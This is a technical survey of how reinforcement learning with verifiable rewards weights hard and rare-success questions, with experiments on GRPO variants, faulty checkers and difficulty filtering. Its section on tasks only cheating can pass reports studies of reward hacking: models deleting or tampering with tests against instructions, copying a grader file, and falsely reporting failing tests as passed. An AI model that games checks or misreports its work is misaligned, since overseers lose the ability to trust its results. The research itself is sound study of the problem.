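To support their weightings, Heckel and colleagues use the same simple model of training that favoured GRPO when only updates counted. In each round, the model moves towards answers with a higher advantage and pays a penalty, of strength β, for straying from its previous version. The best compromise multiplies each answer's probability by e^(A/β), where A is its advantage, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The advantages of right and wrong answers differ by exactly w(p), so each round adds w(p)/β to the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). Treating the rounds as continuous time t gives

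dp/dt = p(1 − p) × w(p)/β

The time needed to get from a low success rate to a high one is therefore the integral of β/(p(1 − p)w(p)) between those two rates. For a fixed total of w, the integral is smallest when w is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which explains the result for GRPO.

This counts an update at a 1% success rate as no more expensive than one at 50%. But when p is small, the chance of a useful group is roughly proportional to p, so the model has to write many more answers for each one. Heckel and colleagues account for this by multiplying the cost of each moment by 1/p. The integrand becomes β/(p²(1 − p)w(p)), and the best w is proportional to the square root of 1/(p²(1 − p)), or

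1/(p√(1 − p))

This is Sqrt-R. An improvement at a low success rate now saves more computation, so the best weighting puts more of its fixed total there.

The difference between GRPO and Sqrt-R is moderate. For a question that starts at 3%, the equations give 7.8 units of time to reach 100% under GRPO and 9.6 under Sqrt-R if only updates count. If time spent sampling also counts, they give 31.8 under GRPO and 23.8 under Sqrt-R.

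The argument supports giving more weight to questions that the model rarely solves, but not to questions it never solves. The mathematical model assumes infinitely large groups and a success rate above zero. Under Linear-R, the equation becomes dp/dt = (1 − p)/β. Because the continuous approximation breaks down at zero, this equation wrongly implies that success rates grow fastest from there. The original rule multiplies the probability of right answers, so a probability of zero stays zero. The mathematical model also treats each question separately, so it leaves out the interference that motivates the extra weight.

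### Four experiments

Heckel and colleagues tested the weightings on four models. Before reinforcement learning, two could barely do the task, and two could already reason fairly well because of earlier training, including supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Scores are the share of test questions a model solved in one attempt.

| Task | Model | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
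| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.025 | About 0.80 with the three new weightings, 0.74 with GRPO and RLOO |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.013 | Around 0.8, with Plateau-R slightly ahead of GRPO |
| MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.53 to 0.56 with every method |
| DAPO-math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 0.3 | About 0.5 with every method |

TinyZero includes puzzles such as making 952 from the numbers 3, 6, 25, 50, 75 and 100. All methods did about equally well for the first 150 to 200 steps. Then GRPO and RLOO levelled off while the new weightings continued to improve. Many questions still had low success rates at step 220, so there were still hard questions for the extra weight to affect. Heckel and colleagues ran Linear-R three times with similar results, so the gap of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

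A fourth weighting, Uniform-R, gives every group the same effective weight and also ended near 0.74. As q approaches 0, its formula gives wrong answers an advantage of −1, the same as Linear-R's. If the implementation follows the formula at q = 0, penalizing all-wrong groups is not enough to produce the gain, and giving easy questions less weight also matters.

On MATH, hardly any questions had a low but non-zero success rate by step 90. This is probably why the weightings made no difference, though the later experiments also used different models and questions. Giving hard questions more weight did no harm in either of the later experiments.

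### When unsolved questions dominate

Heckel and colleagues made an exception for the GSM8K run. The model's starting score was 1.3%, so most groups of 16 answers had no right ones, and the researchers report that these groups dominated the updates under Linear-R and Plateau-R. They therefore set the advantages in all-wrong groups to zero for the first 50 steps with batches of 256 questions, and for the first 100 steps with batches of 128.

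To see how strong this domination can be, suppose a batch has 100 questions with 16 answers each. All the answers to 90 of the questions are wrong, and each of the other ten has four right answers, or 25%.

Under GRPO, the 90 unsolved questions have advantages of zero. In each of the other ten groups, the four right answers each have an advantage of +1.73 and the twelve wrong ones −0.58, so the absolute values add up to about 13.9. These ten questions account for the whole total of 139.

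Under Linear-R, each of the 90 unsolved questions has 16 answers with an advantage of −1, for a total of 1,440 in absolute value. Each of the other ten questions has 4 right answers at +3 and 12 wrong ones at −1, which gives 4 × 3 + 12 × 1 = 24 per question, or 240 in total. The unsolved questions therefore account for 1,440 of 1,680, or 86%. Their share is 84% under Sqrt-R and 82% under Plateau-R, so halving the push makes little difference.

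These shares overstate how much unsolved questions influence the direction of learning, because many of their contributions cancel out. The remaining noise can still harm training, though. The GSM8K runs capped the overall size of each update, and when noise takes an update over such a cap, scaling it down also shrinks the useful part.

On TinyZero, however, when Heckel and colleagues set Plateau-R's advantages in all-wrong groups to zero for the whole run, training became less stable and the final score was lower. A smaller learning rate restored stability but not the score. The modified version still beat GRPO, so part of Plateau-R's improvement over GRPO came from the groups that contained a right answer. Wrong answers in those groups matter too, since a method that used Linear-R's 1/q weight but learned only from right answers did much worse than all the others.

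Timing partly explains why the two results differ. The GSM8K run ignored all-wrong groups only at the start, when they were most numerous, while the TinyZero ablation ignored them throughout. Later in training, the example batch might have 10 unsolved questions and 90 with a success rate of 25%. The unsolved ones would then carry only 7% of the total weight under Linear-R, so training on them could discourage common mistakes without outweighing the other questions.

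But timing can't be the full explanation, because TinyZero also started at a very low score, 2.5%, and didn't need the delay. Perhaps the early mistakes on its puzzles had more in common, so that penalizing them taught the model something useful, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Other ways to shift the weight

Several methods train directly for pass@k. Multiplying the pass@k factor by RLOO's weight of p(1 − p) gives an effective weight of k × p(1 − p)^k in large groups. For k = 8, a question with a 1% success rate gets nearly five times the weight of one at 50%, compared with a fifth of the weight under GRPO. The weight is still zero at p = 0. However, a question gets little weight once a few attempts are enough to solve it, which makes pass@k a poor objective for a product that gives each user one answer. Chen and colleagues cite Yang Yu's (2025) argument that pass@k is useful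 for diagnosing a lack of exploration but should not be the objective.

F-GRPO, the method of Plyusov and colleagues, multiplies GRPO's advantages by (1 − q)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. This raises the relative weight of hard questions only slightly. In large groups, a question with a 1% success rate goes from 20% to 28% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate. The weight of easy questions changes more, dropping from 60% to 27% for a question with a 90% success rate. Groups with no correct answers still contribute nothing.

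Plyusov and colleagues tested this factor with GRPO and two related algorithms on three models, sampling eight answers per question. It raised average pass@256 in mathematics in all nine combinations, by 3.9 percentage points on average, and never lowered average pass@1. Adding it to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. But the original model's pass@256 was already 70.5%, so F-GRPO only prevented a loss. Lowering GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's smaller updates brought pass@256 to 69.2% and pass@1 to 37.8%. Most of the recovery in pass@256 may therefore come from changing the model less.

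Group size matters at least as much. In the same setup, GRPO's pass@256 was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with eight and 70.1% with 32. Plyusov and colleagues attribute the dip to mixed groups that miss a rare kind of right answer, so that the update reinforces only the common kinds. If half of all answers are right and 5% of all answers are of a rare correct kind, the chance of such a group is 45% with two answers, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. The chance is lower with two because those groups often give no update, and with 32 because those groups usually include the rare kind.

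Other methods train on groups of answers that are all wrong but treat the mistakes in them differently. According to Heckel and colleagues, *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le et al., 2025) sets advantages within these groups by how uncertain the model was as it wrote, and *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng et al., 2025) sets them by how confident it was in each wrong answer.

A question can also deserve more weight because its answer is hard for people to check. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 65 volunteers judge claims about images. Five volunteers judged each item, with 20 seconds per judgement. Most people can see that a cloudy sky is not "clear", but they may not notice that a model has described a boat as wooden without good evidence. Their method, DAPO-V, increases the penalty for a wrong answer in proportion to the share of volunteers who misjudged the item.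 It raises the penalties further when the model makes too many errors of this kind, and relaxes them when it makes few.

If every question has a human rating and the overall penalty strength is 1, a question that four out of five volunteers misjudged gets 1.8 times the weight of one that everybody judged correctly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this factor, and Pang and colleagues leave it out. They train only on groups with both right and wrong answers, so a question that is hard for people gets extra weight only if the model sometimes solves it.

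Across three models, DAPO-V raised accuracy on claims that people found hard to check by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points over DAPO, which rewards accuracy alone. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it raised accuracy on these claims from 44.5% to 54.2% and overall accuracy from 70.0% to 72.8%. A constant penalty led to slightly higher overall accuracy than DAPO-V on both Qwen models, but lower accuracy on the hard-to-check claims. In a blinded test of one model, ten participants noticed its remaining errors more often after DAPO-V than before training.

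## What rare and mistaken rewards teach

Extra weight on a hard question amplifies whatever the checker rewarded, so the case for it depends on the rewarded answers being right. They are least likely to be right on very hard questions. Nearly all of the model's answers to those are wrong, so even a checker that seldom makes mistakes can reward more wrong answers than right ones.

### How a small error rate becomes a large one

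Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker rewards all 100 right ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 298 rewarded answers, about one in three, are right.

With a success rate p and a false acceptance rate f, the share of rewarded answers that are right is

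p/(p + (1 − p)f)

| Success rate p | Share right if f = 2% | Share right if f = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 4.8% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 99.8% |

Drawing more samples doesn't improve these shares, because right answers and false acceptances grow in proportion.

Such errors also make GRPO train on questions beyond the model's ability, which would otherwise give no training signal. If f is 2% and the model never answers correctly, about 15% of groups of eight contain a rewarded answer, which is always wrong. Usually there is only one, and it gets an advantage of +2.65.

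How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are consistent. If the checker errs at random, any given wrong answer passes one time in fifty and a right answer passes every time, so training still favours right answers on average. But a checker that ignores units, for example, will accept the same wrong answer every time. In Heckel and colleagues' simple model of training, right answers and consistently accepted wrong ones have the same advantage, so they become more likely at the same rate, and there are still about two of these wrong answers for every right one. The reward can therefore reach 100% while only a third of the answers are right.

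A checker that reads only the final answer also rewards right answers reached by bad reasoning. The formula doesn't count these rewards as errors, but they can do similar damage.

### Training on easy, medium and hard questions

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* provides the most detailed evidence on what hard questions teach. The researchers sampled eight answers to each training problem in MATH and called a problem easy if all eight were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then trained three small models on different subsets, using GRPO with groups of eight, and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

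| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once in eight | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

The fourth row combines easy and medium problems, following the paper's formula for these runs, although an appendix defines the same label as medium problems only. This row is the basis for the claim that a model does better without the hard problems than with the full set.

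The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the gap is half a point for the smaller Qwen model and one point for the larger. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and at both sizes the model trained without hard problems solved one more of them. That problem accounts for the whole gap in the smaller model and most of it in the larger. On DeepSeek-Math, no subset beat the original model, so the comparison there provides little evidence.

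After training on hard problems alone, the larger Qwen model scored 11 points lower than it did after training on the full data, but less than a point lower than it did before training. This suggests that it mostly failed to learn, rather than that the training damaged it.

One reason may be that many of the hard problems gave no reward at all. The paper says it excludes problems on which every answer fails and that "hard" means occasionally solved, yet its formula for hard requires eight failures out of eight. Both descriptions can fit a problem the model rarely solves, because it may fail all eight times and succeed later, but they can't both fit a problem it never solves. The next experiment shows that some never-solved problems remained.

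### One question at a time

The paper's single-problem runs used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and covered ten problems of each kind. The averages below are calculated from the scores the paper reports for each run. The original model scored 31.1 in this comparison.

| Kind of problem | Average of ten runs | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35.1 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| Medium | 35.5 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
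| Hard | 32.6 | 26.0 | 39.8 |

Every easy or medium problem improved the model, while hard problems produced both the best run and the worst.

The best run, however, was on a problem that was probably not hard, since its average reward at the start was 0.43. A problem with a success rate of 43% fails eight times in a row about 1% of the time, which is often enough to put a few such problems in the hard set of a large collection. Without this run, the hard problems average 31.8, barely above the original model's score.

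Three of the other hard problems never earned a reward, so the runs on them had no right answers to learn from. Those runs still ended between 31.2 and 33.1. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, which is another reason to doubt the half-point advantage of leaving hard problems out.

On the remaining six problems, the model's reward started between 0 and 0.02 and eventually reached at least 0.98. Four of these runs ended with scores above the original model's, the highest at 35.5, and two ended below it, at 29.5 and 26.0. A model can therefore learn something useful from rare rewards, but this small sample suggests that training on them is risky, and the training reward does not show when a run has made the model worse.

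The easy and medium problems had similar average starting rewards, 0.81 and 0.73. The experiment therefore mostly compares problems that the model solves about three times in four with problems that it almost never solves. It provides little evidence about success rates of 5% or 20%, where developers face a harder decision.

In one harmful run, the training problem asked for an angle in a geometric figure. The model sometimes wrote the correct answer, 40, with no working, and the checker rewarded it. Over 58 training steps, the model's average response to benchmark questions shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell, so the sample-difficulty study recommends watching response length as an early warning. GRPO's division by length may have sped up the collapse, because it gives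 each token of a short rewarded answer more weight than each token of a long one, but the experimenters didn't test this.

Other examples that the paper lists as harmful hard problems have faults in the data. One asks how much Henry spent on nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7.00 each, which comes to $41 a day, or $574 for the 14 days. The model answers 574, but the answer key lists 41, so the model can earn a reward only by ignoring the 14 days. In another example, the key is 18 and the model writes 18.00.

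### Changes inside the model

The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the models. This separate network describes a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a list of 24,576. Some features respond to recognizable things, such as phrases that introduce a conclusion. This version encourages some features to stay steady from one token to the next, because a line of reasoning runs over many tokens. The experimenters trained it on the model that had learned from the full set, then applied it unchanged to the models trained on each split. They scored each feature by how selectively it responded to words typical of reasoning.

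On this score, 35 features gained strongly only in the model trained on hard problems, compared with 5 only in the model trained on easy problems and 4 only in the one trained on medium problems. But training on hard problems also suppressed the most reasoning features, and many of the patterns it strengthened were superficial, such as the letters that name points in a figure. Training on medium problems strengthened the most reasoning features and suppressed few, while training on easy problems favoured direct calculation.

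This fits the idea that training on hard problems can replace general methods with narrow habits, but it isn't independent proof. The score depends on which words a feature responds to, so a model that reasoned just as well with fewer words like "therefore" would seem to have lost reasoning features. The comparison also can't show that the lost features caused the lower scores.

### When rewarded answers bring no progress

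Even repeated rewards don't guarantee progress. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied questions with a success rate below 10% before training. They call a question unlearnable if the model earned at least one reward on it during training but still had a success rate below 10% once its overall performance had levelled off. To reduce the role of chance, they trained each model three times and counted only questions that met this definition every time.

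The experiments used two Qwen models and one Llama model, with 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of the initially hard questions were unlearnable, and 14% to 32% improved in all three runs. Another 24% to 47% earned no reward in at least one run. The remaining questions changed groups from run to run.

Chen, He and Zhao tested whether the unlearnable questions stayed stuck because they produced too few right answers. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained on eight of them, always one right and seven wrong. When the current batch had no right answer, they reused a right answer from an earlier batch. The questions that had been improving improved more slowly, but the unlearnable ones remained stuck. Training on the unlearnable questions alone, with groups of 64 answers, didn't close the gap. Loosening GRPO's limits on how much the model can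 change didn't close it either.

Flawed reasoning behind right answers may help explain why some questions stay unlearnable. One problem is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The condition amounts to x + y ≤ 4 and z ≤ 4, so the region has a triangular base of area 8, a height of 4 and a volume of 32. The model also answers 32, but it describes the region as a square of area 256 and multiplies by an unjustified factor of 1/8. Reinforcing that solution won't help it solve other geometry problems. When GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind right answers, it gave lower marks on the unlearnable questions than on the others, and the difference widened during training.

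Chen, He and Zhao also compared the gradients of right answers to different questions. The gradients for easy questions pointed in similar directions. Those for unlearnable questions had little in common with the gradients for the rest of the training set, or even with one another, so progress on other questions did little to help the model answer them. The authors conclude that the model represents these unlearnable questions badly.

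A simpler explanation is that lucky answers have little in common, but bad reasoning in the model's own answers doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Training on correct solutions from elsewhere did not close the gap, and neither did adding similar problems and subproblems written by GPT-5. The model learned the subproblems readily but didn't combine them to solve the original problems.

"Unlearnable" is still too strong a word, because the 10% threshold is arbitrary, the models are small, and the label applies to one model under one training procedure. In longer runs, the reward on some of these questions jumped while performance on other problems fell, which suggests memorization. More pretraining on suitable text may help. Two versions of a Llama model with such training had more similar gradients on difficult questions, but the comparison did not show that reinforcement learning then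 succeeded on them.

These results weaken the argument for giving every rare success extra weight. The argument depends on right answers to hard questions being especially informative, but some of those answers contain nothing that transfers to other questions.

### Training with wrong keys

Mistaken rewards aren't always harmful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to between 0% and 90% of the training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well on test questions as with a clean answer key. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science. Llama models got worse in those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on less familiar puzzles about graphs.

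This tolerance may not extend to very hard questions. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. With 30% of the answer keys wrong, the other 70% could still supply plenty of right answers to reward. Questions the model almost never solves supply few right answers to outweigh the mistaken rewards.

Wrong answer keys are concentrated among the questions a model never solves. Suppose 2% of a training set has wrong keys, and the model fails every attempt on 10% of the set. If nearly all the questions with wrong keys are among those failures, they make up about a fifth of them. A developer who gives unsolved questions extra weight is then favoring a group in which wrong keys are about ten times as common as in the full set.

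The differences between models seem to come from what they learned before reinforcement learning. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted answer keys as with clean ones, so it was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Even with correct keys, its reasoning supported its right answers less often than Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues then gave a Llama model further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuned it on written reasoning. After both steps, reinforcement learning improved the model even with 70% of the keys wrong, but after the fine-tuning alone it did not.

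They also trained on just eight questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 percentage points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off, compared with 11 for a Llama model. If almost any small set of solvable questions improves the Qwen model this much, its gains from single easy problems in the sample-difficulty study may come more from its earlier training than from those problems. Other models might not benefit in the same way.

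### Tasks that only cheating can pass

In mathematics, a model mostly gets mistaken rewards by chance. A model that can run programs and edit files can also search for ways to get them, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might delete a failing test, write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected output, or find the answer key.

If a task has no honest solution, only cheating can earn a reward. This is the earlier calculation with p = 0. If the model cheats in 5% of its attempts and always gets away with it, about a third of groups of eight attempts contain at least one cheat, and GRPO makes cheating more likely. On a task that the model solves honestly half the time, the same 5% would account for only about one reward in eleven.

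Some models cheat on such tasks at high rates. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini that gives a model real programming tasks with contradictory tests. The honest response is to report that the tests cannot all pass. Qwen3.6-27B tampered with the tests in 97% of runs on one task, despite instructions not to, and in 41% of runs on another.

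To study what precedes the cheating, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had each model write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They took the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call "task badness". Activity along this direction rose as the model read reports of more failed attempts.

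In Qwen, it also rose over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, and fell afterwards. Runs without cheating showed almost no such rise. Still, 73% of those runs at some point reached the level at which cheating began in other runs, so no fixed level triggers cheating.

The researchers then changed the activity directly. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction cut cheating on the first task from 97% to 39%, and adding it on the second raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Subtracting twice as much eliminated cheating on the first task, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. The amounts that changed the model's behaviour were about ten times the natural rise before a cheat, so that rise probably explains only part of the behaviour.

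The pattern varied between models. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on ImpossibleBench, and subtracting the direction lowered its cheating from 42% to 20%. Changing the direction had no effect on Gemma in a business task with ambiguous rules about opening a competitor's file. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. The researchers also gave GPT-OSS difficult but solvable programming problems and a forbidden function that returned the answer. Subtracting the direction reduced the model's use of the function from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding the direction did not increase its use.

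Harder tasks can lead models to cheat more even when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on data processing and programming tasks, each with a standard and a harder version. The harder versions took about twice as many steps to solve honestly but offered the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. An increase as small as Claude's could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

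All these measurements show that models cheat more when honest work is harder or impossible, which gives reinforcement learning more cheating to reward. But the models had already finished training, so the measurements don't show that hard tasks in the training set caused the cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that rewarding a cheat after a string of failures could strengthen the habit, but they offer this only as a concern.

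Thaman's comparison of two models built on the same pretrained base comes somewhat closer to evidence about training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on fine-tuning, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, cheated in 13.9%. But the rest of their later training differed too, and the comparison doesn't separate hard training tasks from easy ones. Thaman also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, then behaved deceptively in some other tests. Training can therefore teach cheating, but how much of it comes from tasks that are too hard is unknown.

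### Fixing the reward instead of dropping the question

One reply is that the rewards are at fault, so developers should fix them and keep the hard questions. They could build better checkers, reward sound reasoning as well as the final answer, and remove or repair broken tasks.

Better checking has the most direct support. Thaman tightened the environment by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and verifying intermediate steps. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one run before these changes, o3 had to extract a list of identifiers from a large log, but instead found and copied a grader file that already contained them. When it could no longer access that file, it did the task honestly.

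If a developer could cut a checker's false acceptances by a similar factor, from 2% to 0.25%, the share of rewarded answers that are right would rise from 34% to 80% when the model's success rate is 1%. At a success rate of 0.1%, the share would reach only 29%. On an impossible task, a perfect checker rejects every answer, so under GRPO the task does no harm, but it also doesn't teach the model to report the problem.

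Rewards for sound reasoning, often called process rewards, would address cases that no check of the final answer can catch, such as the bare "40" or the lucky volume of 32. In the sample-difficulty study, the experimenters tried a related method. When all answers in a group had the same reward, they ranked the answers by how strongly each activated the features associated with reasoning. They also used these features to adjust the weight of individual tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 38.4 with this method, compared with 36.7 for ordinary training on the full set. But the same paper elsewhere gives 37.6 for ordinary training, which reduces the gain from 1.7 points to 0.8. Strong reasoning features also don't guarantee valid reasoning, and a model might learn to activate them without reasoning any better.

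Results from other substitutes for a checker support that worry. Rahman and colleagues tried rewarding a model's confidence in its answers, and rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of its other answers. Rewarding confidence eventually made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement worked only for Qwen models specialized in mathematics. One of the other models improved for a while, then converged on a single output, so its answers always agreed.

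Removing broken tasks is the least controversial part of the reply. Developers can start looking for them among the unsolved questions, where wrong answer keys are concentrated. Correcting the keys won't make every hard question solvable, though. The model still couldn't learn the unlearnable ones even when it trained on correct solutions.

If the reply is right, a model trained on a fixed set of very hard questions should do better when the checker makes errors less often. The closest experiments each test only part of this prediction. Rahman and colleagues varied the checker's errors during training but discarded the questions that the model never solved. Thaman varied the checks on hard tasks but didn't train any models.

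## Filtering and ordering questions by difficulty

Developers can limit the damage from mistaken rewards by giving the hardest questions no weight. But if they delete those questions permanently, they also lose the ones the model could solve with more attempts or a little more training. A filter therefore needs rules for both excluding questions and bringing them back.

### Keeping a middle band

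Online difficulty filtering chooses the questions again at every training step. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use this procedure:

1. Take the question that training has visited least often and sample 16 answers to it.
2. Estimate its success rate from those answers.
3. Keep the question and its answers if the estimate falls within a chosen band, such as 30% to 70%. Otherwise, leave them out of this step.
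4. Repeat until the batch has 16 questions, then update the model.

A rejected question counts as visited, so it goes to the back of the queue and comes up again on the next pass. In principle, then, no rejection is final. In practice, a narrow band keeps hard questions out for a long time. With 16 answers, a band of 30% to 70% requires between 5 and 11 right ones. The binomial formula gives these chances of passing:

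| True success rate | At least one right and one wrong answer | 5 to 11 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | practically zero |
| 5% | 56% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 81% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 97% | 20% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 92% |

A question with a 10% success rate gets through about once in 59 visits, and only when the model has been unusually lucky.

### Why the middle?

Bae and colleagues justify the band by asking how far training could move the model on each question. Like Heckel and colleagues, they include a penalty of strength β, but here it is for straying from the starting model. They then calculate the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the starting model and the ideal result of this training:

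ln(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, because there is nothing to reinforce or nothing left to improve. When β is large, it is close to

p(1 − p)/(2β²)

which is highest at p = 0.5. The factor p(1 − p) is also RLOO's effective weight.

Bae and colleagues present this approximation as a lower bound, but it can exceed the exact value. With p = 0.5 and β = 1, it gives 0.125, while the exact value is 0.120. That difference is trivial, but it becomes important when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives 4.3 at a success rate of 50%, 6.7 at 10% and 5.3 at 1%. As β shrinks further, the peak moves towards p = β. DAPO has no such penalty, so by this measure the model would learn most from the hardest solvable questions.

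But the measure describes how far the model could eventually move, not how quickly. Speed is a better reason to favor questions of medium difficulty, where GRPO's average update is already strongest. Training only on a narrow band of difficulty also removes most of the weight that hard questions still had. It discards answers the model has already written, so it saves compute on updates but not on sampling.

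### What the thresholds did

Bae and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,100 worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO using different filters. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Groups kept, by share of right answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 28.1 |
| 10% to 90% | 28.4 |
| 20% to 80% | 29.8 |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1 |
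| 40% to 60% | 29.9 |
| Above 0%, including 100% | 24.9 |
| Below 100%, including 0% | 24.2 |

(The paper prints 27.3 in the second row, but the five scores average 28.1.)

The last two rows are odd because all six one-sided filters in the experiment scored below plain GRPO. Groups with identical correctness carry almost no signal under GRPO, apart from small rewards for format and language, so replacing some of them with useful groups shouldn't make the model worse. Perhaps scores vary by a point or two between runs by chance. The best band's gain of 3.8 points is larger than that, and larger than the gain of a point or less that the sample-difficulty study found from permanently leaving out hard problems. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30% to 70% band raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8.

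The narrowest band exceeded plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but it needed so many extra answers to fill each batch that training took longer overall than with wider bands.

### What dynamic sampling costs

The wide filter in the table's second row comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*. They noticed that as training progressed, the model answered more and more questions correctly every time, which left fewer useful groups in each batch. Their method, dynamic sampling, discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draws new questions until the batch is full. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. It was the last of five changes to GRPO, so the gain may depend on the other four.

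How many answers does this waste? If a group has both right and wrong answers with probability m, the expected number of groups per usable one is 1/m. The formula for m given earlier, 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, leads to these costs:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 per usable group | Groups of 16 per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.9 (104 answers) | 6.7 (108 answers) |
| 10% | 1.8 (14 answers) | 1.2 (20 answers) |
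| 50% | 1.01 (8 answers) | 1.00 (16 answers) |

At a success rate of 1%, DAPO therefore discards about 92 answers for each usable group of 16. These figures apply when every question is equally hard. If half the questions have a success rate of 1% and the other half 50%, DAPO draws 1.7 groups on average for each usable one, and only 13% of the usable groups come from the hard half.

Yu and colleagues argue that the extra sampling adds little time because the few longest answers determine how long each step takes in a synchronized system, and because the model needs fewer steps. That argument is weaker if the processors have no idle time to fill. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling used more compute without improving accuracy, with groups of eight answers. But it describes dynamic sampling as removing right answers from within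 a group, whereas DAPO discards whole groups, so if the code matched that description, the experiment tested a different method.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) samples more answers for the questions that need them. It objects that DAPO samples the same number for every question, and so discards most groups from hard questions and narrows training to questions of medium difficulty. But plain GRPO would have given the discarded groups advantages of zero anyway, and DAPO replaces them in the batch without changing how much hard questions count relative to others. The objection applies more strongly to a pass-rate band of 30% to 70%, which rejects groups that GRPO could have learned from.

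### Sampling in proportion to failure

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) instead recorded the model's success rate p on each question and sampled questions in proportion to 1 − p. A question the model never solves comes up twice as often as one it solves half the time, and ten times as often as one it solves 90% of the time.

Kimi's rule directs practice to the model's weaknesses, but also potentially to impossible questions. Suppose a set has 200 questions with a success rate of zero and 800 with a success rate of 50%. Under uniform sampling, the impossible questions make up 20% of the draws. Under Kimi's rule, they make up 200/(200 + 400), or 33%. Once the model's success rate on the other 800 reaches 95%, their share rises to 200/(200 + 40), or 83%. Kimi's algorithm subtracts the average reward, so the draws of impossible questions produce no reward signal.

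The Kimi Team first cleaned its questions by excluding multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, and removing any question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. These steps reduce mistaken rewards, but they can miss questions with wrong answer keys. *STEP* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, which moves samples from easy tasks towards tasks whose estimated success rate is low but above zero.

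Little evidence supports Kimi's rule itself. When the team compared sampling strategies, it tested a different approach, training on all questions for 24 iterations and then only on hard ones. This did better than sampling uniformly throughout.

Like any reweighting, choosing questions by difficulty changes what training maximizes. *MGE-PO* (2026), whose sampler favours partly mastered questions, acknowledges that it doesn't correct for this.

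### Easy questions first

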